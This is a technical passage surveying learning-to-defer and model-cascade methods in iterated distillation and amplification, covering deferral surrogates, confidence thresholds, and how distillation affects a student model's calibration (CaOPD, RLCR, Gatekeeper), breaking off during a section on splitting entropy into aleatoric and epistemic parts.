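In two-stage training, the student is already fixed and only the deferral rule is learned. Mao, Mohri and colleagues argue in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) that retraining a large language model together with a deferral rule could take weeks or months. In one of their motivating cases, smaller models distilled from a large one defer to it where appropriate.

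Their second stage chooses between keeping the student's answer and deferring. For each example, "keep" has weight 1 if the student was right and 0 if wrong. "Defer" has weight 1 minus a penalty, which can include both the stronger system's error and the price of the call. Averaged over many similar inputs, these weights are s(x) and t(x) − c. Picking the option with the larger average weight means deferring when t(x) − c exceeds s(x), which is again the best rule.

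They prove a bound for this procedure with two terms, one for the shortfall in the student's training and one for the shortfall in the deferral rule's training. With the usual logistic loss, each term grows with the square root of its shortfall. For a single stronger system and costs of at most 1, a deferral rule whose surrogate loss is 0.0001 above its minimum adds at most about 0.03 to the bound, so even a small training error can loosen the bound noticeably.

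The 2023 surrogates have realizable consistency only when the cost of deferring is constant, not when it depends on whether the stronger system is right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to such costs. For a choice between two systems, such as a student and its teacher, their two-stage surrogates have Bayes-consistency, realizable consistency and a bound of the kind described above. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) extends Bayes-consistency to any number of classifiers, whether a router picks one of them or they run as a cascade.

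Two-stage training is the natural choice for a student that has already been distilled. It leaves the student's answers unchanged, and the rule can be a small network for which each pass over the training data takes seconds. It requires examples that both systems have answered and for which the correct answer is known. These examples should be held out from distillation, because the student is right more often on inputs it trained on, and a rule trained on those inputs would defer too rarely. Two-stage training cannot make a weak student better at the inputs it keeps.

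### The trouble with a shared list of scores

When a single softmax covers both the answers and "defer", raising the probability of "defer" lowers the total probability of the answers. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this distorts training even when the surrogate loss is consistent. They focus mainly on systems with several experts, each with its own "defer" output.

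With the original surrogate, each expert that is right on an example adds another term to the loss. If six of eight experts are right, the example can have up to seven times the usual influence on training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training focuses on them at the expense of inputs where it is hard to choose between answering and deferring. Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert removes this effect, but training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, and the system can stop deferring to a specialist that is rarely the top choice.

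Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the two probabilities separately. A softmax gives the probability of each answer, and an independent output for each expert gives the probability that that expert is right. The system compares the largest answer probability with the largest expert probability. On CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, it classified about 92% of images correctly, compared with 91% for a classifier with no experts. The accuracy of a competing method that shares scores between answers and experts fell from 86% with 8 experts to 78% with 32.

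A student backed by one amplified system has only one "defer" output, so the amplification is at most twofold, but some problems remain. In the three-answer example, a designer can recover the stronger system's accuracy from the "defer" share by computing 0.444 / (1 − 0.444) = 0.80. If an imperfectly trained network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the same calculation gives 1.5, which is not a probability. Montreuil and colleagues also cite earlier findings that the shared design can leave the classifier undertrained even with a single expert. Separate outputs are an easy precaution, and they provide an estimate of t(x) to check against the record.

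### When plain confidence is enough

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers fast ("System 1") models for routine decisions. It takes the opposite view of cascades, arguing that the viability of passing uncertain cases to a large model "rests entirely on the System 1 model's calibration quality". Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when such a view is justified.

They prove that a confidence threshold matches the best rule at every deferral rate if sorting inputs by s(x) gives the same order as sorting them by s(x) − t(x). The simplest case is a stronger system that is equally accurate on all inputs. If its chance of being right is 0.95 on every input and each deferral carries a penalty of 0.05, the best rule defers whenever the student's chance of being right is below 0.90. The condition also holds when the stronger system is less accurate on hard inputs, provided its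 lead over the student keeps growing as the student's confidence falls.

The condition fails when both systems fail on the hardest inputs. Suppose a student multiplies short numbers correctly and usually gets medium ones wrong, while the amplified system gets both right but fails on very long ones. The student is least confident on the very long numbers, so a confidence threshold sends those to the amplified system first, even though it fails on them too. The medium numbers, where the amplified system would help, come second.

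Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations of this kind with image classifiers. In the first, the larger model was a specialist, trained on all the dog pictures in ImageNet but only a small fraction of the others. A confidence threshold also sent it non-dog pictures, on which it was worse than the small model. In the second, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, so that neither model could do well on those classes. The threshold still sent images from them to the larger model. In the third, they trained both models on data with few examples of some classes and tested them on a balanced set, where the larger model did better on the rare classes.

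Their remedy is a small network that reads the smaller model's output probabilities and predicts the difference in correctness between the two models: 1 if only the larger was right, −1 if only the smaller was, and 0 otherwise. They train it on held-out examples, and it decides whether to defer without running the larger model. Such rules were more accurate than a confidence threshold in all three situations over much of the range of deferral rates. With noisy labels, they learned not to defer inputs on which the smaller model's confidence was extremely low, because the larger model would not have helped.

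When the larger model was better at everything, the learned rules gained little or nothing. They can also overfit. When the larger model was a dog specialist that had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and a rule that did well on its training examples did poorly on new ones, even though the network had only two small hidden layers. If the first model's output doesn't help predict when the larger model will succeed, the best prediction is a constant, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold again.

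An amplified system could resemble either case. If it is accurate on all the inputs the student receives, the student's confidence is enough to decide when to defer. If it relies on breaking questions into parts, it may be a specialist, excellent on questions that break down well and no better than the student on the rest.

### Two AUROC terms

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived an identity that shows why a high AUROC for the student's confidence is not sufficient. It compares escalating the inputs with the lowest scores against escalating the same number at random, and averages the gain in accuracy over all deferral rates from 0 to 1. For a student with accuracy a and a stronger system with accuracy b,

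average gain = a(1 − a)(AUROC_student − ½) − b(1 − b)(AUROC_stronger − ½)

Both AUROCs use the student's score. AUROC_student, the usual one, measures how well that score separates the inputs the student gets right from those it gets wrong. AUROC_stronger measures how well the same score separates the inputs the stronger system gets right from those it gets wrong.

To prove this, we rank the inputs by score and let ρ be an input's position, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Averaged over all deferral rates, the score-based rule escalates an input with frequency 1 − ρ, while random escalation does so half the time. The input's contribution to the difference between the two rules is therefore ½ − ρ times the change in correctness from escalating it. Averaging over inputs gives the covariance of ρ with the student's correctness minus its covariance with the stronger system's correctness, and each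 covariance equals one of the terms above.

Suppose the student is right on 70% of inputs, the stronger system is right on 80%, and AUROC_student is 0.80. If the student's confidence is unrelated to the stronger system's errors, AUROC_stronger is 0.5 and the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. If AUROC_stronger is also 0.80, the gain falls to 1.5 points. At 0.90, the gain is −0.1 points, so choosing inputs at random would do slightly better. The student's confidence detects the student's own errors equally well in all three cases, but in the last case it mostly detects questions that are hard for both systems.

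This matters less when the stronger system is more accurate. If that system is right on 98% of inputs, even an AUROC_stronger of 0.90 subtracts only 0.8 points, because few calls can be wasted on inputs it gets wrong.

Bouchard tested the effect on five benchmarks with eight language models, using simulated confidence scores that each had an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting whether its own model was correct. In one version, the score depended only on whether that model was correct. In another, much of the score came from the question's difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong. The table gives results for the first model in cascades of up to three models, where the later models together serve as the stronger system.

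| Benchmark | AUROC_stronger, own correctness only | AUROC_stronger, mostly shared difficulty | Gain, own correctness only | Gain, mostly shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 | −0.1 |

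The gains are in percentage points over random escalation. Shared difficulty removed most of the gain on two benchmarks and all of it on the other three. The scores were artificial. The confidence scores Bouchard computed from the models' real outputs were much weaker, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for predicting whether the first model was correct.

Bouchard also compared real scores trained for different targets. One predicted whether the first model's response was right, using a numerical summary of the question and that response. Another used the same summary to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the first, as Jitkrittum and colleagues had done. In cascades of at most two models, predicting the difference raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and left it about the same on MMLU.

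This is good evidence for training on the comparison, but a simple score is hard to beat. Bouchard also tried five scores computed directly from the probabilities of the generated words, without training. On MMLU and SimpleQA, the best of these beat both scores trained on the difference; on the other three benchmarks, it lost to at least one of them by 0.2 to 0.7 points. A designer with little labelled data loses little by starting with an untrained score, and can measure AUROC_stronger on a few hundred held-out examples to see whether a learned comparison is worth the effort.

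### Looking up the stronger model's advantage

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a comparison that needs almost no training. They calibrate a small and a large model on validation examples, then sort those examples by the small model's confidence into bins of equal size. In each bin, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's to get the large model's calibrated confidence advantage. The small model answers inputs that fall in the bins with the smallest advantage, and the large model answers the rest. Only the small model has to run on a new input before this decision is made.

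In the opening example, this method could make the right choice if A and B were typical of their confidence levels. Inputs at 0.55 would have an advantage of 0.01 and inputs at 0.70 an advantage of 0.25, so the method would defer those at 0.70 first. But it treats all inputs in a bin alike. If half the inputs at 0.55 are too hard for both models and half are easy for the large one, the lookup assigns both halves the same average advantage. If the advantage shrinks steadily as confidence rises, the method makes the same decisions as an ordinary confidence threshold.

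Hao and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the small and large models a cascade recovers, averaged over all rates of calling the large model. Choosing between the models at random scores 0.5. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, their method scored about 0.70 on MMLU, 0.69 on short programming tasks and 0.75 on school mathematics. It beat random choice, the same method without calibration, and a trained router that predicts which model will do better. They did not compare it with a plain threshold on the small model's confidence, so the results don't show how much taking the large model into account helped.

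The estimates are also imprecise even after calibration. On MMLU, calibration halved the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on test questions, from 0.18 to 0.09. That average error is still larger than the 0.05 call cost in the opening example. The bins can still be in the right order, but a designer could not rely on these estimates to defer exactly where the advantage exceeds 0.05.

The lookup also depends on new inputs resembling the validation examples. The method scored 0.80 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Hao and colleagues corrupted the photographs at the heaviest level, the score fell to 0.64 with random noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog, which is little better than choosing at random.

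## Whether distillation leaves a student calibrated about its own limits

The deferral rules described so far take the student's confidence as given. In IDA, the student learns that confidence by imitating a system that fails less often than the student does.

### How imitation can teach false confidence

Suppose an amplified system multiplies four-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time and ends every answer with "Confidence: 0.99", so its confidence is calibrated. A student trains on many of these answers but, like the small transformer in Bai and colleagues' experiment, never learns the middle digits. It does learn the confidence line, which is the easiest part because it never changes. The student therefore writes wrong products followed by a confidence of 0.99, which is accurate for the amplified system's whole tree of calls but not for the student's single call.

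The probabilities the student gives to its digits need not go wrong in the same way. Distillation usually minimises cross-entropy, which gives the student a loss of −log q when it assigned probability q to the teacher's token (a word, part of a word or a digit). If the student cannot work out a middle digit and all ten look equally likely, its average loss is lowest, at 2.3, when it gives each a probability of 0.1. Putting 0.91 on one digit and 0.01 on each of the others raises the average loss to about 4.2. A student can therefore write "0.99" after a digit to which it gave a probability of 0.1.

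These probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, compares a large teacher with a small student and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration. An overconfident teacher makes the problem worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, argue that standard training often makes a teacher put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the student can't learn which questions are hard. They first retrain the teacher to be less certain on hard examples. Where its top answer is still wrong, they move some of that answer's probability to the right one before distillation. Across five text-classification tasks, their smallest student averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method.

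Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 image classifiers into two small students. The teachers' calibration error accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each student's accuracy, while the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% for one student and 56% for the other. This is a good reason to calibrate a teacher, but the result is about the students' accuracy, and a well-calibrated teacher can still produce a student with the false 0.99 above.

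### Calibrated against the data or against the teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) measured the calibration of students distilled to predict the next token of web text. The teachers, in seven sizes, were all well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.4% and 0.6%. The students each had 198 million parameters. Some learned to match the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens, and others learned only the teacher's most probable token.

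Suppose a teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the words do occur at those rates. A student that matches the full distribution predicts the first word with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. A student trained only on the teacher's top word sees the first word every time, so its confidence approaches 1, although it is still right only 60% of the time. Its prediction nevertheless matches the teacher's top word every time.

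In the experiment, students trained on the teacher's full distribution were calibrated against the text but underconfident about matching the teacher's top word. Those trained on the top word were calibrated about matching it but overconfident against the text. When Busbridge and colleagues extended training from about 4 billion tokens to more than 100 billion, each kind of student became better calibrated on the measure that matched its training and worse on the other.

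To see which kind of calibration deferral needs, let d(x) be the probability that the teacher's answer would differ from the student's. As before, s(x) and t(x) are their chances of being right, and c is the price of a call. Deferring changes the outcome only when the two answers differ, so

t(x) − s(x) ≤ d(x)

If d(x), the probability that the teacher would answer differently, is below c, the call cannot be worth its cost. For a student calibrated against its teacher's top answer, d(x) is 1 minus the student's confidence. In the three-word example, this student correctly keeps the input, because the teacher would have chosen the same word. A student calibrated against the data reports a confidence of 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would mean paying for a call that returns the same word.

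A student's confidence that it will match its teacher helps a designer decide when to call that teacher. But it doesn't reveal errors that both models share, so a designer who wants to promise an error rate needs confidence calibrated against the truth. A designer who can estimate both can use them together. If a student is 99% likely to match its teacher but only 60% likely to be right, any handoff should go to a person or a different system.

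An amplified system usually returns one final answer, so distillation in IDA resembles training on the top answer. If repeated runs give different answers and the training data include each answer as often as it occurs, the student can learn that spread. The filters of Zhang and Parkes and of Lee and colleagues discard disagreements, which removes some of this evidence that an input is hard.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared the confidence of students trained on the full distribution with that of their teachers. When a student was unsure, a large teacher tended to be more confident, and students matched large teachers least well where those teachers were most confident. Since the teachers were well calibrated overall, this suggests that low student confidence often marked inputs on which calling the teacher would help. However, the evidence covers only single tokens, and an answer can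 contain hundreds.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidence that a student states in its responses. It used on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on responses it has written itself. The same model served as student and teacher, but only the teacher saw a correct solution along with the question. In a method called SDFT, the solution comes from the dataset, and in one called SDPO, it is a successful attempt by the student. The student writes a response that ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model then scores each token of that response with and without the solution, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the tokens that state the confidence.

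Zhang and colleagues use three propositions to explain why this might cause overconfidence. Let X be the question and Z the extra material. Let μ(X) be the chance of a right answer given the question alone, and μ_T(X, Z) the chance given both.

- If Z helps predict whether the answer is right, no function of X alone can equal μ_T(X, Z). The best estimate from X, in squared error, is μ(X). For example, if the extra material raises the chance of success to 1.0 half the time and leaves it at 0.4 otherwise, a student that cannot see the material does best to report 0.7.
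- If Z helps predict the response, the teacher's distribution over responses is on average less spread out than the distribution given X alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that matching the teacher forces the student to concentrate its own probabilities too.
- If the extra material raises the chance of success on some questions and lowers it on none, the average of μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X) is positive. A student that learns to report the teacher's chance of success is overconfident by this difference.

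The first proposition does not by itself predict overconfidence, because 0.7 is the correct figure for that student. The inequality in the second proposition is a standard fact about entropy, but the argument based on it can fail. For example, if the extra material points to answer A half the time and to B the other half, with equal certainty, the student minimizes its loss by giving A and B equal probability. Only the third proposition predicts an error in one direction.

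In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the solution shown to the teacher ends with a confidence of 1.0. Some of the students' overconfidence in these experiments may also come directly from copying that number.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties, so a score below 0.5 need not be worse than chance. CaOPD, explained below, is the paper's remedy.

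| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chemistry | none | 31.0% | 0.897 | 58.7 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | 48.1 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| | SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.382 | −11.8 | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3, tool use | none | 64.7% | 0.971 | 32.4 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | 32.0 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
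| | SDFT with CaOPD | 70.6% | 0.699 | −0.7 | 0.228 | 0.555 |
| Olmo, chemistry | none | 33.8% | 0.831 | 49.3 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 0.882 | 43.0 | 0.429 | 0.397 |
| | SDFT with CaOPD | 44.8% | 0.529 | 8.1 | 0.176 | 0.568 |
| Olmo, tool use | none | 54.4% | 0.911 | 36.7 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.981 | 30.5 | 0.304 | 0.503 |
| | SDFT with CaOPD | 72.1% | 0.891 | 17.0 | 0.177 | 0.580 |

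In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation leaves much of the models' existing overconfidence in place. This is a weaker finding than their claim that distillation widens the overconfidence gap. Both models were badly overconfident before distillation, and the gap narrowed in all four settings with both SDFT and SDPO. Mean confidence rose towards 1, but accuracy rose more. On chemistry, SDPO raised Qwen3's accuracy to 80.6% and cut its gap from 58.7 points to 12.9.

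The ranking column matters more for deferral, and its worst result is Qwen3 on tool use. After SDFT, the ranking score there fell from 0.396 to 0.085, so the AUROC can be at most 0.54 even if every remaining pair is a tie. A confidence threshold would do little better in that setting than deferring at random. This drop is not typical, as the ranking score rose in two of the other three SDFT settings and fell in one, and it rose in all four SDPO settings.

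Using a larger model did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues applied SDFT to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and mean confidence stayed near 1 at every size. They also gave the chemistry questions to twelve commercial and open models and describe the results as a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". Most of the twelve were overconfident, but a highly capable model can evidently be well calibrated too. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 0.838, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident.

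### From extra information to extra computation

An amplified system sees the same question as the student, without an answer sheet, and does more work on it. If that work involves no randomness, the record of its calls is a function of the question and so adds no information in the technical sense. The premises of the first two propositions then fail, because the teacher's chance of success can be computed from X alone by running the whole tree.

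A student limited to one call may be unable to compute that function. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that an answer is either right or wrong once a model has given it, but a predictor that lacks information or computation can still be uncertain which. A student that cannot compute the middle digits of a long product lacks them just as it lacks a solution it has never seen. The main idea of the first proposition still holds if "no function of the question" is changed to "no function that the student can compute in one call".

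The third carries over most directly. Its proof requires only that the teacher succeeds at least as often as the student on every question and more often on some. Amplified systems are built to do this. A student that learned to report its teacher's chance of success would be overconfident by exactly t(x) − s(x). That difference is also the gain from deferring, before subtracting the price of the call, so the student's confidence would be most inflated on the inputs where a call would help most. If the amplified system were right 95% of the time on every kind of input, the student would report 0.95 on everything, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

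Whether a student becomes calibrated about its own limits depends on the training data. A designer can delete the teacher's statements of confidence from that data and use the student's output probabilities to measure confidence instead, though its answers may still sound certain.

Distillation from a separate, stronger model can also leave false confidence in place, for a reason unconnected with copying. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, trained small models on mathematics with larger ones as teachers. In a common form of on-policy distillation, the correction to a token that the student wrote is proportional to

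|log p_T − log p_S| × (1 − p_S)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. If the student gives it 0.99 and the teacher 0.50, the correction is 0.007. If the student gives it 0.50 and the teacher 0.25, the correction is 0.35. The student's confident mistake therefore receives about a fiftieth of the correction, although the two probabilities are further apart. In their main experiment, 72% of tokens had a student probability above 0.9, and these tokens supplied only 2.4% of the total correction.

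Cao and colleagues replaced this expression with the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.49 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The trained student then assigned very high probabilities less often, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 51.8. Calibration error also fell on one of these benchmarks, where they measured confidence by the agreement among eight sampled answers. Changing the loss alone can therefore reduce some of a student's overconfidence.

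### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's own record

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but discards the teacher's confidence.

1. The student answers several times without the extra material. Eight attempts is the default.
2. A checker marks the attempts. If six of the eight are right, the student's measured success rate is 0.75.
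3. The procedure writes 0.75 over the confidence in the student's training response, and over the confidence in the solution shown to the teacher.
4. Distillation proceeds as before. The student learns the reasoning from the better-informed teacher and learns to write 0.75 at the end.

The student keeps changing during training, so the procedure measures its success rate repeatedly. All attempts at the same question share one target, so right and wrong attempts both get 0.75. The number of attempts matters because a single attempt can only give a target of 0 or 1. Models trained with four or fewer attempts per question stayed overconfident, and returns diminished quickly beyond eight. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so CaOPD only adds the marking. With SDFT, CaOPD also has to generate the extra attempts, but neither version adds a model call after deployment.

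As the table shows, CaOPD lowered ECE and raised the ranking score in all four SDFT settings, while accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Both measures also improved in every SDPO setting, where accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.7 points. ECE fell most for Qwen3 on tool use, from 0.298 to 0.133.

A small gap between mean confidence and accuracy can hide large errors on individual answers. For Qwen3 on tool use, SDFT with CaOPD brought the gap to −0.7 points, which Zhang and colleagues describe as exceptionally well aligned. But the ECE was 0.228, because confidence was too high on some answers and too low on others, and these errors cancelled in the average. On chemistry, the same model's mean confidence was 11.8 points below its accuracy, so a threshold applied to its uncorrected confidence would defer too often.

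The improvement carried over only partly to the domain on which the student had not trained.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE, SDFT | ECE, CaOPD | Ranking, SDFT | Ranking, CaOPD | Ranking, CaOPD trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | tool use | chemistry | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.348 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3 | chemistry | tool use | 0.329 | 0.307 | 0.166 | 0.332 | 0.555 |
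| Olmo | tool use | chemistry | 0.574 | 0.371 | 0.287 | 0.411 | 0.568 |
| Olmo | chemistry | tool use | 0.381 | 0.320 | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.580 |

The table gives little support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the student learns a general skill of reporting its own uncertainty. When Qwen3 moved from tool use to chemistry, its ECE fell because it reported lower confidence overall (mean 0.334), but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the ordinary student. When it moved from chemistry to tool use, its mean confidence was 0.954 with an accuracy of 64.7%, almost the same as before any training. In IDA, a designer would therefore have to remeasure the student's success rate in each round, as well as reset the threshold.

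CaOPD also gave better-calibrated confidence than SDFT when models trained on one domain and then the other, with an ECE of 0.126 for Qwen3 on chemistry after earlier training on tool use. But each test used the domain the model had trained on last, so the results do not show whether the model stayed calibrated on the first domain.

CaOPD needs a checker, which many tasks in IDA lack. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the rate at which the student's attempts agreed with the teacher's answer as the confidence target. For Qwen3 with SDFT, this was nearly as good as using a checker. ECE was 0.271 on chemistry, compared with 0.266 with the checker, and 0.240 on tool use, compared with 0.228. The method suits IDA because the amplified system has to answer the training questions anyway, and eight student calls take little compute compared with a tree of decompositions. The resulting confidence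 would describe agreement with the amplified system, so it would miss errors that the two share, as described above. The experiment was also easier than IDA would be, because its teacher had seen a correct solution.

A teacher can instead judge the student's work. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, using labels from a search for supporting evidence. Small models struggled with this, so a stronger model trained the same way then supplied corrections on text the small models had written. The teacher should label a false statement "unreliable" however sure it is of its own answer, so its certainty does not pass to the student. This second stage raised a combined score for factual accuracy and helpfulness from 63.2 to 66.1 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 69.1 to 70.6 for an 8-billion-parameter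 model. The score does not measure calibration separately.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using CaOPD students at the front of a cascade but did not test this. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time, but its mean confidence was roughly 0.3. That is more useful than the 1.0 that ordinary SDFT produced, but a threshold of 0.5 would probably send back many questions the model could have answered.

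### Rewarding accurate confidence

A student can also learn confidence by trial and error. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has a model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer costs only 0.01.

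Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favours both honest confidence and the best available answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest at q = p. Substituting p for q leaves p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and to report its true chance.

Some penalties for bad probabilities give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected score of −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, and 0 for an answer it knows to be wrong. It would therefore score better by giving the wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

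They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. For each question, they removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other question sets. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, and with other ways of getting a confidence score from the ordinarily trained model.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
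|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

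On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The probability of the answer's tokens ranked right and wrong answers slightly better than RLCR's confidence scores did, although it was badly calibrated. A designer who only needs a deferral threshold for familiar questions could use that probability and skip the extra training. RLCR did clearly better on the other six datasets. Its AUROC hardly fell there, but its ECE rose to 0.21, so the order of its confidence scores transferred much better than their values. A threshold set on HotpotQA would therefore need adjusting for other datasets.

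Part of the skill that HotpotQA measures may help little with deferral. Two thirds of the questions lacked a paragraph needed to answer them, and a stronger system given the same text would lack it too.

Estimates of the loss in accuracy differ widely. When Zhang and colleagues trained their two models with RLCR, accuracy was 3.8 to 8.7 points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They were promoting a rival method, but the reward itself suggests one possible reason for the loss. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of success, raising that chance from 5% to 15% on a hard question increases the expected reward by only 0.02, compared with 0.10 when the reward counts only right answers. The model therefore has little incentive to improve on the questions it is most likely to get wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines a reward for right answers with the Brier score, and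 aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

Damani and colleagues found that a short phase of fine-tuning on worked examples of uncertainty before RLCR gave the best calibration in their mathematics experiments, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the model forgot some of what it had known.

### Making a small model unsure where it is wrong

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, designed a loss called Gatekeeper specifically for cascades. It applies to a small model that has finished its usual training, with or without distillation, and changes the model's output probabilities instead of a stated number. The loss is

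L = α × L_correct + (1 − α) × L_incorrect

For examples the small model currently gets right, L_correct is ordinary cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the right answer. For examples it gets wrong, L_incorrect measures how far its probabilities are from being equal. On a four-option question, a wrong answer with 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others adds 1.22 to this term, while 0.25 on every option adds nothing. After this fine-tuning, the system uses an ordinary confidence threshold to choose which inputs to hand over.

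In Gatekeeper, the model's current answers determine which examples count as wrong, so an example can move between the correct and wrong groups during training. For text, Gatekeeper sorts individual tokens this way. *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* instead divides examples into easy and hard ones before training.

Gatekeeper's loss does not push the model towards the right answer on examples it gets wrong, so the model stops learning them. A low value of the setting α makes the model more cautious, and a high value favours accuracy on what it already does well. Rabanser and colleagues score a cascade by how close it comes to the ideal of handing over only the small model's errors. On this measure, Gatekeeper scored twice as high as an untuned model on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and seven and ten times as high on two sets of school science questions.

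That ideal ignores t(x), so Gatekeeper also lowers confidence on questions that both models get wrong. The method needs enough errors to learn from, so it again needs examples held out from distillation.

As with CaOPD, Gatekeeper's success on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that earlier work on cascades mostly used clean inputs similar to the training data, and examines the open question of whether Gatekeeper's calibration remains effective on corrupted inputs.

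## Uncertainty that a stronger system can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Suppose a student must say whether the fourth digit of 4,837 × 6,291 is even and whether a fair coin will land heads. If it never learned to compute the middle digits of a product, it can do no better than give "yes" a probability of about 0.5 on both questions. The amplified system can work out that the product is 30,429,567 and answer yes to the first, but it can't predict the coin any better than the student can. A confidence threshold treats the two questions alike, even though deferring raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to nearly 1 on the first and leaves it at 0.5 on the second.

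Uncertainty about the product is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge or skill, while uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning it lies in the question itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also uses the coin as an example, since no further context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. A probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from little data.

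### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two kinds uses several models that answer the same question. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers y

Entropy is zero when a model is certain and 1 bit when it gives two answers equal probability. Averaging the models' probabilities gives a pooled prediction, whose entropy splits into two parts:

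entropy of the pooled prediction = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information

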